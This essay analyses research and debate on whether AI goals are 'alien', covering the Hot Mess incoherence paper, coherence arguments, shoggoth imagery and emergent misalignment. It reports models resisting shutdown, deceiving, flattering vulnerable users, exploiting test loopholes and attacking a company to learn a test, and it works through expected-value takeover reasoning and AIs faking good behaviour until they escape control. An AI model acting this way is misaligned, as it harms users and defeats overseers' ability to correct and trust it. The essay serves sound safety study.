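Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent from run to run on the easier MMLU questions but less consistent on the hardest ones. Bias fell with size at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly for hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed much the same pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

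A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was small compared with the rise when a model happened to reason longer than usual. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini, variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. In the example with five passes out of ten, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.025 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. But an AI acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

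Only one experiment came close to testing goals. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They read this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably, which would be encouraging if it holds for larger systems. However, every training example came from a procedure that was already heading for the right point, so the networks had little chance to learn a wrong objective, unlike in CoinRun, where two goals fitted the training equally well.

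They conclude from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the reward had little room to differ from what they wanted. Where it does differ, they worry that the resulting bias would become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources would shrink and this one wouldn't. For example, an AI that had learned to want thumbs-up signals would get better at obtaining them.

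### Two meanings of "incoherent"

RobertM, a LessWrong user, quickly objected to the paper in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. His main complaint was that it shifts between two meanings of "incoherent". In everyday English, an incoherent agent is confused and works against itself. In the paper's technical sense, it is one whose errors come mostly from variance. By this definition, a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth would be extremely incoherent, though it would hardly ever go wrong, and a rock would be perfectly coherent. The score doesn't show whether a system has a goal that conflicts with ours.

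He also pointed out that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the optimiser experiment missed the target because they couldn't follow the procedure, not because they were misaligned. So an error-incoherence of 0 isn't evidence of a wrong goal. A high score isn't evidence against one either. A commenter noted that the best way to play many games is to be unpredictable. A perfect player of such a game would vary its moves, and the measure would treat that as noise.

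RobertM thought the paper's abstract emphasised the few results in which larger models were more incoherent. A commenter defending the paper challenged RobertM's summary of its figures, and he softened it. He still found nothing in the experiments that could support predictions about superintelligence.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to fixed rules, and very few dynamical systems behave like optimisers of a fixed objective. In the paper's terms, the optimisers have "measure zero" among all such systems, so a system picked at random would almost surely not be one. In a reply included in RobertM's post, Claude Opus 4.5 argues that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training finds them. This seems right, and the Alignment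 Forum's argument from the enormous number of possible minds has the same weakness, because training doesn't pick systems or minds at random.

The finding about length has its own critics, who accept the correlation but doubt the explanation. One commenter found it unsurprising that harder tasks produce more mistakes, since nobody expects deliberate misbehaviour to increase with difficulty. The comparison of longer and shorter attempts at the same question partly answers this. But another critic on LessWrong argued that the comparison still can't show anything about the models, because on many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering, and the experiments don't rule this out.

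A third objection is that one number covers failures with different causes. Another LessWrong writer separated three of them, using an AI that works on a long task:

- It read a warning early on, but thousands of words later the warning no longer affects what it does.
- It never looked for the warning, though a single question or search would have turned it up.
- It had the warning in view and did the harmful thing anyway.

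Repeating the warning just before the decision should fix the first kind of failure, and prompting the AI to ask for more information should fix the second. Failures that remain after both are the third kind. Only these are candidates for a misaligned goal, and the paper's measure doesn't separate them from the rest. The writer predicted that forgotten warnings cause most of the incoherence in long runs, but nobody had tested this.

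In a comment under RobertM's post, the paper's team agreed with some of the criticism. They said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run agree with each other. They also agreed that some of their writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions. Their blog summary now refers to error incoherence, calls the results "a piece of evidence" and includes a paragraph on the framework's limits, while the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses just "incoherence".

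Consistency within a single run matters because an AI could adopt a different goal in each of ten runs and pursue each one competently to the end. Its results would vary widely between runs, but every run might be dangerous. The commenter who defended the paper thought such an AI would be unstable, because it would need to retain a lot of information about its goal from one day to the next, and if it lost that information it would pick a new goal and flail. This is a good reason to doubt that random goals could drive a long project, but it is weaker for an AI that keeps written notes, because the notes could preserve the goal.

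The same commenter gave the best defence of the paper's relevance. Many pessimists about alignment believe that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does. Such an AI would fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it repeatedly ran past the coin. The commenter therefore took scattered failures in new situations as weak but real evidence against the pessimists. RobertM replied that he expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, and that either pattern is compatible with an AI that deceives its testers. Both points seem fair, because scattered failures are some evidence against an AI that openly acts on a wrong goal during testing, but almost none against one that behaves well until testing is over.

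### Whether drives that conflict can be harmless

Critics of the hot mess theory also disagree among themselves about what coherence is. One commenter under RobertM's post thinks Google was, in a reasonable sense, more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable today. In the same sense, a person who takes up acrobatics without connecting it to the rest of their life becomes more capable and a little less coherent. The commenter sees no need for all of a capable agent's projects to serve one grand project, and thinks many people on LessWrong may be mistaken about this.

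A reply distinguished between having many goals and having goals that undo each other. Somebody who likes acrobatics, cooking and chess has complicated values but may pursue all three well, while somebody who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment is working against themselves. The questions in Sohl-Dickstein's survey mixed these up by asking both whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. In the schema, an AI with a long list of weights that never changes can still act very effectively. If its weights reverse between contexts, it can waste effort, as when an assistant fixes a program in one setting and breaks it in another.

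But the waste may not make the AI safe. According to the same reply, a more intelligent agent could permanently disempower a less intelligent one despite its own internal conflicts, and might find it more worthwhile to pursue what it wants than to spend effort resolving them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a tangle of drives is dangerous for a different reason. In a passage of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Carlsmith quotes, they argue that an AI with a great many tangled preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy can always satisfy it a little better. Such an AI can never be fully satisfied, so it has a reason to take everything.

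The argument depends partly on the number of drives. Suppose, for illustration, that each drive independently has a 1% chance of being open-ended. The chance that at least one is open-ended is then about 10% with 10 drives, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300. The last step of the argument also works in the schema, because a sum can always grow if one of its terms can.

Carlsmith questions the claim that there will be many drives, because an AI can be alien without being complicated. It might care only about some strange correlate of reward, for instance, and an AI with one drive is much less likely to have an open-ended drive than an AI with many. It is also doubtful that the drives are independent, because one training process shapes them all, so they could easily all be limited or all be open-ended.

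His more important objection is that an open-ended drive gives an AI *some* reason to seize power, which may not be enough. As the previous section described, he thinks the AI's aversion to the methods and its fear of failing can outweigh its ambition. Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 5 to an AI, that it counts the use of the necessary methods as a cost of 10, and that a failed attempt would cost it another 20. With a 90% chance of success, an attempt is worth

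0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 − 10 = −7.5

and the AI doesn't try. If it later becomes so powerful that it can't fail, and finds a method it doesn't mind using, the same attempt is worth +5. The drive hasn't changed, but now it decides the matter.

Drives that depend on context would also make a long plan harder, though not impossible. Taking over the world would presumably require many steps in many settings, and an open-ended drive that was active only during, say, financial work would have no influence in the rest. The AI might give away in one setting what it had gathered in another. But while the drive was active, the AI could start copies of itself that did only financial work, or leave programs running that would carry on without it.

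### Whether competence forces a single goal

According to well-known *coherence arguments*, a powerful AI wouldn't stay divided in this way. On this view, we should expect it to behave as if it were maximising one consistent utility function, because any other agent will sometimes choose a course that leaves it worse off than another it could have taken. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky has been a strong proponent of these arguments.

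The standard illustration is a *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap to a fruit they like better. Starting with a plum, they pay for a pear, then for an apple, then for a plum. They are back where they started but three pennies poorer, and they would make the same trades again. The argument is that a powerful AI wouldn't keep losing money like this.

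An AI with context-bound drives could have a consistent ranking in each context and still lose in the same way. The assistant that helps in chat and sabotages in the project might spend an hour telling the user how to repair the program, then an hour breaking it again, and repeat this indefinitely.

Carlsmith is sceptical of coherence arguments, partly because he doubts that the theorems behind them, on their own, imply anything about how a real system must behave. He also distinguishes between preferences that run in a circle at one moment and preferences that change over time. Someone who refuses to lie may refuse even when telling one lie now would prevent them from telling five later. At each moment they can rank their options consistently, giving great weight to not lying at that moment, even though they aren't minimising the total number of lies they tell. The theorems don't refer to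 time, so he doesn't see how they would rule this out. The same reply covers preferences that change with the setting, as long as the AI's ranking is consistent within each one.

Finally, if an AI loses little by having divided drives, neither it nor its developers would have much reason to get rid of them. Similarly, a person who wants to succeed in life usually gains more from a class in public speaking than from removing every circular preference.

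The evidence from language models is limited. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences are less often circular, which gives some support to the coherence side. But the study measured what models say they prefer, and an AI could give the same answers everywhere while acting differently from one setting to the next.

Carlsmith accepts a simpler version of the worry that doesn't rely on theorems. If an AI tenaciously pursues a long-term result, anything else it cares about will sometimes get in the way, and the harder it pursues that result, the more pressure there is on whatever restrains it. Developers will want to build such AIs because customers will pay for systems that can achieve real-world results over months or years. He takes this possibility more seriously than the idea that training will produce an ambitious drive by accident. But he sees no obvious commercial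 demand for an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe.

He hopes for an AI that pursues a long-term result only when someone instructs it to. Different copies would receive different instructions, so from the outside their goals would seem to change with the context. But every copy would choose its actions by whether they followed its instructions. Such an AI would not have context-bound drives in the sense used here, because only the instructions would change, while the weight it gave to following them would stay the same.

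The demand for long projects may also make AIs' drives more coherent, which the theorems can't guarantee. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one commenter found it ridiculous to suggest that AIs are becoming less coherent when the whole industry is trying to make them work coherently for longer. An AI that had to carry one project through conversations, code and email over several weeks would do badly if its drives reversed at every change of setting. Training on such projects would therefore push the drives into agreement, at least across the settings the projects covered, whether or not the goal they came to share was the intended one.

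## Which of these meanings earlier writing ran together

An argument for one of the four differences sometimes establishes another as well, but sometimes it only seems to, because both are called "alien". To tell these cases apart, we need to know how the differences depend on one another.

### How the four differences depend on one another

In the schema, an AI's goal comes with a list of weights w(c), one for each thing it might care about in context c. Let H be the set of lists that at least one human would accept. An AI has strange weights if its list lies outside H. Every list in H gives zero weight to paperclips for their own sake, so an AI that wants paperclips for their own sake has strange weights. A foreign end is therefore a limiting case of a strange weight, where all humans agree on zero. But an AI can have strange weights without a foreign end, as Yudkowsky's mind without boredom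 does. It gives zero weight to something people value, but it wants nothing that people don't.

A final goal that uses a foreign concept is itself foreign, because people can't value something they have no concept of. But a final goal can be foreign even if all its concepts are familiar, such as the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. An AI can also use foreign concepts to pursue a familiar goal. AlphaZero planned with unfamiliar chess ideas, but its goal was still to win.

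These three differences can be ordered from weakest to strongest as strange weights, foreign ends, and foreign concepts in the goal. Evidence for one also counts for any weaker one, but it needs an extra premise to count for a stronger one.

The top rung has no sharp boundary. Strictly, an AI that cared about "shmonesty" would have a foreign end, since no human has quite that concept. But Carlsmith also imagines Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty and would disagree about it in a few far-fetched cases. Nobody would call Sally's honesty foreign to Bob's. So H has to include the ordinary range of human concepts, and it is partly a matter of judgement how far outside that range a concept must fall to count as foreign.

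An AI's drives can depend on context at any rung of the ladder or on the ground. An AI might want paperclips only while it is running a factory. Or it might have ordinary human drives in every setting but weight them differently in each, as a good nurse would in the chat window and as a spiteful colleague would in the software project. The ladder has four positions, counting the ground, and at each one the drives may stay the same across settings or change. That makes eight possible profiles, and someone might call seven of them alien.

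### What each text calls alien

LessWrong's short entry on alien values has the plainest use of the word: "An alien will have, in all probability, alien values." The first "alien" refers to where a creature comes from and the second to what it wants. The entry connects them on the grounds that no rule requires minds to value life or liberty, and that the range of possible values is even wider for creatures that didn't evolve. But a wide range doesn't make strange values probable unless minds get their values from it more or less at random. Three of the entry's examples are easy to understand but strange in different ways. Paperclips and heaps of a prime number of rocks are foreign ends. A creature that values only non-sentient life is closer to a strange weight, since plenty of people care about forests for their own sake but hardly anyone cares about nothing else.

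In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky used "alien" as praise. He wrote that a future no longer guided by human values would be "Not strange and alien and wonderful" but merely tiled with paperclips. The flawed minds in the essay have strange weights, since each lacks just one thing that humans value. Later, he discusses a paperclip maximiser, which has a foreign end and none of our values. He gives both kinds of mind the same verdict without marking the change. In his defence, he says that he is only delivering a conclusion, and that the full argument runs through 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

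In item 33 of *AGI ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that the AI "is utterly alien on a staggering scale". In context, he means that its thoughts are made up of concepts foreign to us. The item makes no claim about what the AI wants.

By early 2023 people were drawing language models as a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The LessWrong post *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* describes the usual picture as a human face over "a vast alien intelligence". A related image is the alien actress, who plays human parts without being like any of them.

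Readers have found at least three claims in the shoggoth:

- Some commenters under the post take it to be the process that predicts the next token (a token is a fragment of text, the unit in which a model reads and writes). On this reading, the machinery is alien.
- A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* takes it to be a warning about concepts. If an assistant plays Abraham Lincoln, our idea of kindness is a poor guide to what it will do.
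- Yudkowsky gave the monster a motive. The shoggoth post's writer quotes him as saying that "the actual shoggoth has a motivation Z". This is a claim about ends.

In the exchange about Lincoln, another commenter replied that a model playing Lincoln would draw on its own rough picture of what people mean by kindness, much as a good actor can play a serial killer without feeling any urge to kill. The first commenter accepted the comparison and added that context matters, because an actor behaves like Lincoln on a film set but very differently at home or in police custody.

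The picture of a model as an actor doesn't require a hidden motive. *Large language models as actors* (2025) reproduces a thread by the data scientist Colin Fraser, who introduces "the Shoggoth" simply as a name for the model that writes the lines of a character called Claude, while the user writes the other half of the dialogue. In a philosophy paper, Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a "zoo of positions" on which language models merely play roles. Roughly, these positions hold that a model's output resembles some character's behaviour, but the model itself lacks genuine mental states and so has no private wishes.

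Carlsmith summarises the first premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the claim that current methods will produce AIs "motivated by a complex tangle of strange alien drives". This claim is mainly about foreign ends and partly about foreign concepts, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect the drives to match human concepts only loosely. The word "tangle" also suggests that no single drive dominates, yet the next premise in Carlsmith's summary is about what such AIs "most want".

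| Text | What is alien | Foreign ends | Foreign concepts | Strange weights | Context-bound drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong's entry | A creature's values | Yes | No | One example | No |
| *Value is Fragile* | A good future | Yes, at the end | No | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky's item 33 | An AI's thoughts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shoggoth and alien actress | Whatever produces the characters | On some readings | On some readings | No | In the characters |
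| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An AI's drives | Yes | In part | Only as a hypothetical | Many drives, but one overall want |

### Whether anything behind the mask wants something

Nobody in the discussion of the shoggoth post thought the machinery was familiar, but they disagreed about whether the model wants anything. The post compared the search for the model's true self to a shell game, in which the victim keeps guessing which shell hides the ball after the swindler has removed it. On this view, a language model is a pile of masks, some kind and some cruel, none of which is its true self.

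One commenter used an analogy to defend the idea that a language model could have a real goal behind the characters it plays. In the analogy, an agent loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. Somebody could arrange the balls to simulate an agent that wants to take over the world of balls or, with a small change, an agent that wants only a pint of chocolate ice cream. The simulated agents have very different goals, but the agent moving the balls has the same goal throughout. Similarly, a language model might have a goal such as predicting the next token, whichever character it is playing.

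The goal of predicting the next token accurately would be foreign to humans, since nobody wants that for its own sake. But the post's writer replied that knowing an AI has this goal tells us very little about whether it is safe, because a good next-token predictor can produce either a helpful assistant or a paperclip maximiser. Another commenter pointed out that "having a goal" can mean either that a system's behaviour tends to have a certain result, or that the system holds an internal representation of a target, compares it with what it perceives, and acts on the difference. Training a model to predict text gives it a goal in the first sense, but the shoggoth with a motivation must have one in the second sense.

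So alien machinery implies an alien goal only if whatever produces the characters has a goal of its own. One commenter argued that it eventually would, because the process that chooses and runs the characters must be at least as capable as the smartest character it can play. Once a character reached human-level general intelligence, the process would have reached it too, and the process's habits would then amount to goals. The post's writer objected that physics produces human beings without being intelligent or wanting anything. The commenter answered that physics is wasteful, whereas a model has limited computing power and must choose which details to work out.

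This answer gives some reason to think that a good predictor has to be clever, but much less reason to think that it wants anything beyond good predictions, since the orthogonality thesis holds that skill and goals can vary independently. The post suggested a way to look for a further goal. A human actor may play every part in whatever way will make them famous. Similarly, if a model had a real goal behind its characters, very different characters should all be biased in the same direction.

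### From foreign concepts to foreign ends

An AI whose goal uses a foreign concept has, by definition, a foreign end. But item 33 is about the concepts an AI thinks with, which may never enter its goal. To infer foreign ends from foreign concepts, Wentworth's simplified argument needs the premise that human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's terms, so the AI can build a goal only from its own categories.

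A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* pointed out that an AI with no access at all to our concepts also couldn't use our science. It wouldn't understand our equations or our books about electrons, so it would have to redo the experiments itself, which might take decades or centuries however fast it could think. Meanwhile it would be bad at manipulating people and might not even recognise them as a threat, and we could unplug it. An AI that has learned physics from our textbooks must share many of our concepts. It might still lack the ones that matter most for values, as Yudkowsky suspects, but then the argument has to be about those concepts in particular.

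Wentworth's more realistic version, in which the translation exists but is long, escapes this objection but needs a different premise, that the AI's concept has to be exactly right, or very nearly so, to avoid disaster. Suppose that spelling out "human" in the AI's terms takes 40 distinctions, and that training has a 99% chance of getting each one right. It then has about a 67% chance of getting all 40 right. With 400 distinctions, the chance falls below 2%. (Real distinctions wouldn't be independent, so the numbers are only illustrative.) But training would still get 396 of the 400 right on average, and whether the resulting AI is dangerous depends on which four it got wrong and how hard it optimizes in the cases they affect.

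### Alien goals and alien outcomes

An AI with slightly wrong weights may turn the universe into something nobody recognises, but in that case "alien" describes the result rather than the goal. The mind that replays one perfect experience for ever would make a very strange universe out of an ordinary wish for good experiences. The argument from slightly wrong weights to an alien outcome needs at least two extra premises. The first is that the weights and curves are wrong in a way that extreme optimisation makes worse, as in the example of the 100 units. The second is that nobody stops the optimiser. Carlsmith notes that most discussions of value fragility assume a single optimiser that no other actor checks.

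If an alien goal is simply one that would produce a world we'd find worthless, some of our own descendants might have alien goals. The economist Robin Hanson has made this point in his long-running criticism of writing about AI risk, which Carlsmith examines in another essay. Human values have changed enormously over history, and Hanson argues that competition and technological change drove this more than reasoning did. He expects people to keep drifting away from what we care about even without AI. Carlsmith doubts some of the history but finds the point uncomfortable. If our descendants' values became as worthless to us as a paperclip maximiser's, a person who cares about the future would have the same reason to want control over those descendants as over AIs.

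Anyone who claims that AIs are a special case therefore has to show that they will differ from us more than our descendants will. Carlsmith thinks there is an answer along these lines, because AIs differ psychologically from humans much more than humans differ from one another. But that is a separate claim, and it needs evidence other than the strangeness of the outcome, since familiar goals can lead to strange outcomes too.

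Hanson also accuses these writers of "othering" AIs, meaning that the prospect of capable and very different beings triggers a general fear of difference. He doesn't expect AI values to be so alien, because people will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs, and because law and social pressure will constrain them as they constrain us. Carlsmith replies that Hanson moves too quickly from fitting into the economy to having values like ours. An AI can do an accountant's job perfectly without wanting anything an accountant wants. Carlsmith also doubts that laws against killing or robbing people would still work if AIs held most of the hard power. So pessimists aren't the only ones confused about what makes a goal alien. Hanson infers that AIs will have familiar goals because they will do familiar jobs, much as some readers of the shoggoth picture infer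 alien goals from the way AIs work internally.

A commenter under the same essay added that the usual story treats AIs as one group. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a side and have little to gain from acting as one. AIs might not form a side either. This is easy to miss when we call them all "alien", because the word describes each AI only by its distance from us. A paperclip maximiser and a machine that wants correct numbers of stones are as alien to each other as they are to us. They might still cooperate against people if it suited them both, but not because both are alien to us.

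### What a tangle of drives most wants

The shoggoth post describes a thought experiment about a superintelligent language model that becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and turns the world into paperclips if the number is odd. It makes no sense to ask what this model "most wants" until someone has typed a word.

In the schema, the best outcome for an AI is the situation s that maximises V(s, c), so if the weights change with c, the best outcome can change too. An argument that moves from a tangle of drives to what the AI most wants therefore leaves out c. This is harmless if the tangle is stable, because a sum with a thousand fixed terms still has a maximum. If the drives are context-bound, the argument also needs the premise that something will unify them, such as training on long projects or pressure on the AI to stop working against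 itself.

Alternatively, one drive might determine the outcome even if the AI's drives never unify. The model in the thought experiment has no overall goal, but if someone gives it control of the world's factories and starts the prompt with "The", which has three letters, it makes paperclips. This may kill everyone before anyone can enter a second prompt. The AI's goals don't have to stay the same over time for this to happen, but it has to gain power while a dangerous drive is active, and what it does then has to be hard to reverse.

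### "Exactly right" under another name

Carlsmith thinks the argument from alienness is a new version of an older argument. He sets both out in the same four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Current methods will produce AIs whose motives are *strange and alien*.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that humans would find basically valueless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and get what it most wants.
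4. So if we build superintelligence with current methods, we will get a world that humans would find basically valueless.

Replacing the words in italics with "not exactly right" gives the older argument. On this diagnosis, being alien is just one way motives can be not exactly right, and an AI with thoroughly human motives and a minor flaw would be in the same position. Carlsmith grants the second step for an AI that optimises long-term goals extremely hard, but he denies that we need to build one.

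Yudkowsky distinguishes the two arguments himself in a comment that Carlsmith quotes. He says the book doesn't rely much on the fragility of value, because current technology is too crude to produce a close miss, such as an AI that cares about love, fun and novelty but not music or freedom. He thinks it more likely that training will get a few parts of the goal roughly right, but that the AI's favourite outcome will be very far from what its makers hoped once it can look beyond the situations it trained on. Carlsmith takes the comment as evidence that the two arguments are continuous.

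He seems right that they have the same structure, but the size of the miss affects how good each step is. In the example of the 100 units, how much humans lost from a near miss depended on the shape of human values, so for a near miss the second step depends on it too. An AI that wants only paperclips spends nothing on either good, and humans score zero under both formulas in that example, so the second step is much safer for a wide miss.

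It also makes the first step harder to defend. Training will almost certainly get something slightly wrong, but it is far less certain to produce an AI that cares about nothing we value, given that the AI starts out from human writing and developers can correct what they see. Each version of the argument therefore has one easy step and one hard one. The worst conflation would be to defend the first step by pointing out that training is never perfect and the second by pointing out that paperclips are worthless, because these observations, though both true, are about different AIs.

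### Judging by behaviour

Carlsmith also argues that people look for human-likeness in a system's machinery when they should look at how the whole system behaves. He even says that human-likeness, in the relevant sense, consists in behaving well in new situations. He compares picking out the pictures in a set that contain cats with picking out the options in a set that are compatible with an instruction. If a system can learn the first task well enough to be useful on unfamiliar pictures, however odd its method, he sees no obvious reason why it couldn't learn the second.

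This lets him say precisely what he thinks is missing from the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If an AI's motives are alien, it will do something odd on some inputs. It doesn't follow that the odd behaviour will appear on the inputs that matter, where the AI has a real chance to seize power, or that it will be an attempt to seize power. For example, an AI that answers in gibberish when someone gives it control of a bank has generalised badly, but it hasn't tried to seize power.

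However, Carlsmith also uses a second standard. In a footnote he explains that by "human-like motivations" he means motivations built out of human-like concepts, so a genuine paperclip maximiser would count as human-like. By the standard of behaviour, a machine that converts the planet into paperclips would be very unlike a human. His argument still holds, because neither standard refers to machinery. But when he writes that AI motivations may be "alien", a reader has to check whether he means that the AI's concepts would be strange or that its behaviour would be.

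A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected to relying on behaviour. The commenter argued that an AI that wants only to maximise its reward will work well for as long as it can't escape control, and that nobody should be surprised if it stops once it can. In the commenter's view, predicting this requires asking what the AI is reasoning towards, which a record of good behaviour doesn't show. Carlsmith partly agrees. His plan requires developers to rule out AIs that fake good behaviour before they draw any conclusions from tests. Once they have done so, he thinks, tests can reveal a great deal. For example, testing early humans in enough unusual situations could have shown that they didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake.

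The exchange suggests separating the question of whether a goal is human-like from the question of how to find out. As Carlsmith says, whether a goal is human-like depends on what the AI would do across the situations it could face. If an AI might be pretending, its internal workings could be better evidence than its behavior so far.

### Whether any difference will do

Yudkowsky could reply that he doesn't need to sort the differences. If a superintelligence with any one of them would be fatal, it doesn't matter which one holds, as long as at least one does. *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list, with strange concepts as one item among many. The copy on the website of his institute, MIRI, includes his explanation that he doesn't consider any of the difficulties impossible to solve, given a century and unlimited retries. He expects people to fail because they won't get the retries.

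In his comment under Wentworth's post, he also treats the difficulty of pointing an AI in a chosen direction as separate from the question of concepts and as the likelier source of their disagreement. Wentworth replied that he doubted this, because he doesn't expect that kind of training to point an AI reliably either. Wentworth therefore rejects item 33 but shares the worry about pointing an AI, so the two are separate claims.

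This is a good defence of the forecast that an advanced AI will differ from us in some way, but it gives weaker support to the forecast of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an advanced AI will have at least one of the four differences. If half of the AIs that differ from us would be catastrophic, the risk is about 48%, and if one in twenty would be, it is about 5%. People could therefore agree on the 95% and still disagree tenfold about the risk. The share that would be catastrophic depends on the extra premises, which aren't the same for each difference.

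Yudkowsky and Soares give a general reason to think the second figure is high, in a passage Carlsmith quotes. Today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent AI would meet them constantly, because it is more intelligent and has more options. Any difference would then have many chances to show. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable, because developers might be able to raise an AI's abilities only where it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. The AI would still face a change when it got that freedom, but a smaller one.

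It would be unfair to accuse item 33 or Wentworth of running these meanings together. Item 33 makes one claim, and Wentworth spells out each step from strange concepts to extinction and says where he has oversimplified. *Value is Fragile* is more open to the criticism because it treats a mind missing one of our values and a mind with none of them as the same kind of disaster. The shoggoth is the most open to it, because a drawing can suggest a conclusion without stating any premises. A person can look at a monster behind a mask, agree that language models work in strange ways, and come away believing that the models have secret plans.

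Confusing these differences also leads to worse choices about what to work on. Wentworth mentions a technique his hopes might rest on, which he calls retargeting the search. Roughly, researchers would find the part of an AI that plans and point it at a concept the AI already has. A commenter under his post similarly hoped that someone who could read an AI's internal states well enough could extract a decent mathematical representation of human values from them. Both ideas remain possible if the AI has foreign ends but shares our concepts, because it would have a concept of human welfare even though it doesn't pursue human welfare. If item 33 is right about the concepts that matter, the AI has no suitable concept for researchers to use. And if the AI's drives depend on context, a planner that researchers retarget in one setting may not control the AI's behavior in the next.

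## What the misbehaviour of current models shows

Researchers have documented many cases of AI misbehaviour, and each can be checked for the four differences. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they mostly seemed to be trying to finish the task, shifting between human-like characters, or pursuing goals that people can recognise, such as being helpful or harmless. He thought some may have come to want power or survival for its own sake after first needing it as a means. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a goal that seemed strange, though he warned that this "could change fast".

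In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AIs are acquiring odd impulses and instincts, a bit like a squirrel's.

Most of the cases fit both views at first glance.

| What happened | If the drive is strange | If the motive is familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots flattered users who were losing touch with reality | Strange weights: agreement outweighs the user's sanity | The chatbot aims to please and misreads the user |
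| Models trained on insecure code gave hostile answers on other subjects | Context-bound drives | The model plays a villain |
| ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins | A foreign end | A verbal habit |
| Models exploited loopholes in tests | A foreign end: the score itself | The model wants the job done and cuts corners |
| Agents attacked a company to learn how a test worked | Strange weights: passing outweighs other people's property | Exam cheating, with some loyalty to the group |
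| A model reasoned in garbled phrases | Foreign concepts | Private shorthand |

### Flattery

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, recent chatbots have flattered users to the point of inducing psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. They blame training, which often rewarded flattery and, they think, left the chatbots with something like a basic drive to flatter. This can seriously harm vulnerable users. They give no figures for how often this happens. It is also hard to tell from individual cases how much the chatbot contributed, since someone already becoming ill might have got worse anyway.

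As with the assistant that reassured the man with chest pains, the goal is an ordinary human one, so if anything is alien here, it is how much weight the chatbots give it. But *If Anyone Builds It* ascribes two different goals to these chatbots, flattering people and doing whatever makes people press thumbs-up. Yudkowsky and Soares say modern AIs are actually learning the second instead of learning to do what is good for people. If a user hated flattery and marked it down, a chatbot with a drive to flatter would keep flattering, while one that wanted good ratings would become blunt.

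The chatbot might also weigh its goals reasonably but fail to notice that the user is ill. To check this, a tester could state in the prompt that the user is in crisis and that agreement is making the crisis worse. If the flattery stops, the chatbot had missed a fact, and better training in recognising illness might fix the problem. If the flattery continues, the tester could ask the chatbot to summarise the user's beliefs for a doctor, in a report the user will never see. A chatbot that still calls the beliefs brilliant isn't seeking the user's approval.

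### Insecure code and the villain

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow task could make it misbehave broadly, which they called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned (further trained) several models on examples of code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, and they also began to give toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

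In the control experiments, secure code had no such effect, and the same insecure code mostly had none when the examples presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two versions of the insecure-code data had nearly identical text but different implied intent.

The popular explanation is that the model has changed character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) summarises a version called the persona selection model. In this version, a model learns during pretraining to play the many kinds of people who appear in human writing, and later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. If the assistant quietly puts security holes in a user's code, that is evidence that it is malicious, so training strengthens malicious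 traits in general. If the user asked for the holes to teach a class, the code is no evidence of malice.

On this view AI goals are human-like by default, because the characters come from us. That wouldn't make them safe, and a very human character might be a poor choice for an AI. Carlsmith notes that humans generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and developers want an AI to accept the nearest equivalents, shutdown and retraining.

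Some of the evidence for the persona account is strong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and that it associates with personas. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had no fine-tuning produced misalignment, up to 45.4% at the highest strength. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers both removed and added the supposed cause, and misalignment fell and rose accordingly.

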